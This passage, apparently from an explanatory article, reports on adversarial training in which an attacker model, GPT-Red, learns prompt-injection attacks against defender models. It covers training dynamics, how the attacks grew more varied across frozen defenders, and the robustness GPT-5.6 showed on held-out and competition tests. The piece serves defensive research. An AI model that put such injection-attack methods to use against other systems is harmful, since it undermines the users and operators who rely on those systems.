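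The attacker earns a reward for a successful attack, and the defender earns one for resisting it and completing its original task. These rewards usually aren't exact opposites, so the zero-sum theorem doesn't apply. Wallace and colleagues rely on measurements instead, and write that robustness "remains far from solved".

They studied the stability of training in smaller experiments with one attacker and one defender. The attacker's success rate repeatedly rose as it found something new and dipped as the defender adapted, but neither side seemed to be cycling through the same strategies. Later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at beating every version of the defender. The defender's robustness on tests outside its training also rose fairly steadily, and ended higher than when it trained against a fixed attacker. These results are better evidence of progress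 than a stable success rate between the current attacker and defender, since players who cycle can also be evenly matched.

With only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. In another experiment, the researchers trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. Many worked less well there, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each defender's own weaknesses. The experiment shows that the attacks became more varied, but because the defenders were frozen, it doesn't measure how much more robust a defender would become by training on those attacks.

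OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It trained the model on the weaker half of a set of attacks and kept the stronger half for testing, along with whole datasets and the entire domain of agentic coding. On these held-out tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. An equilibrium defender would resist all of them, though scoring errors make a perfect result impossible on some tests.

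Results were better in scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition, where fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that human contestants had written for the competition, although the grader wrongly counted one as a success. The human attacks were an easier test than GPT-Red's, which had succeeded more often against an older model, GPT-5.1, in the same scenarios.

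GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, so the 4% measures how well its skills carry over to a new defender that it can query a limited number of times. In Go, by contrast, the adversaries that beat KataGo's defended networks had first trained further against those networks.
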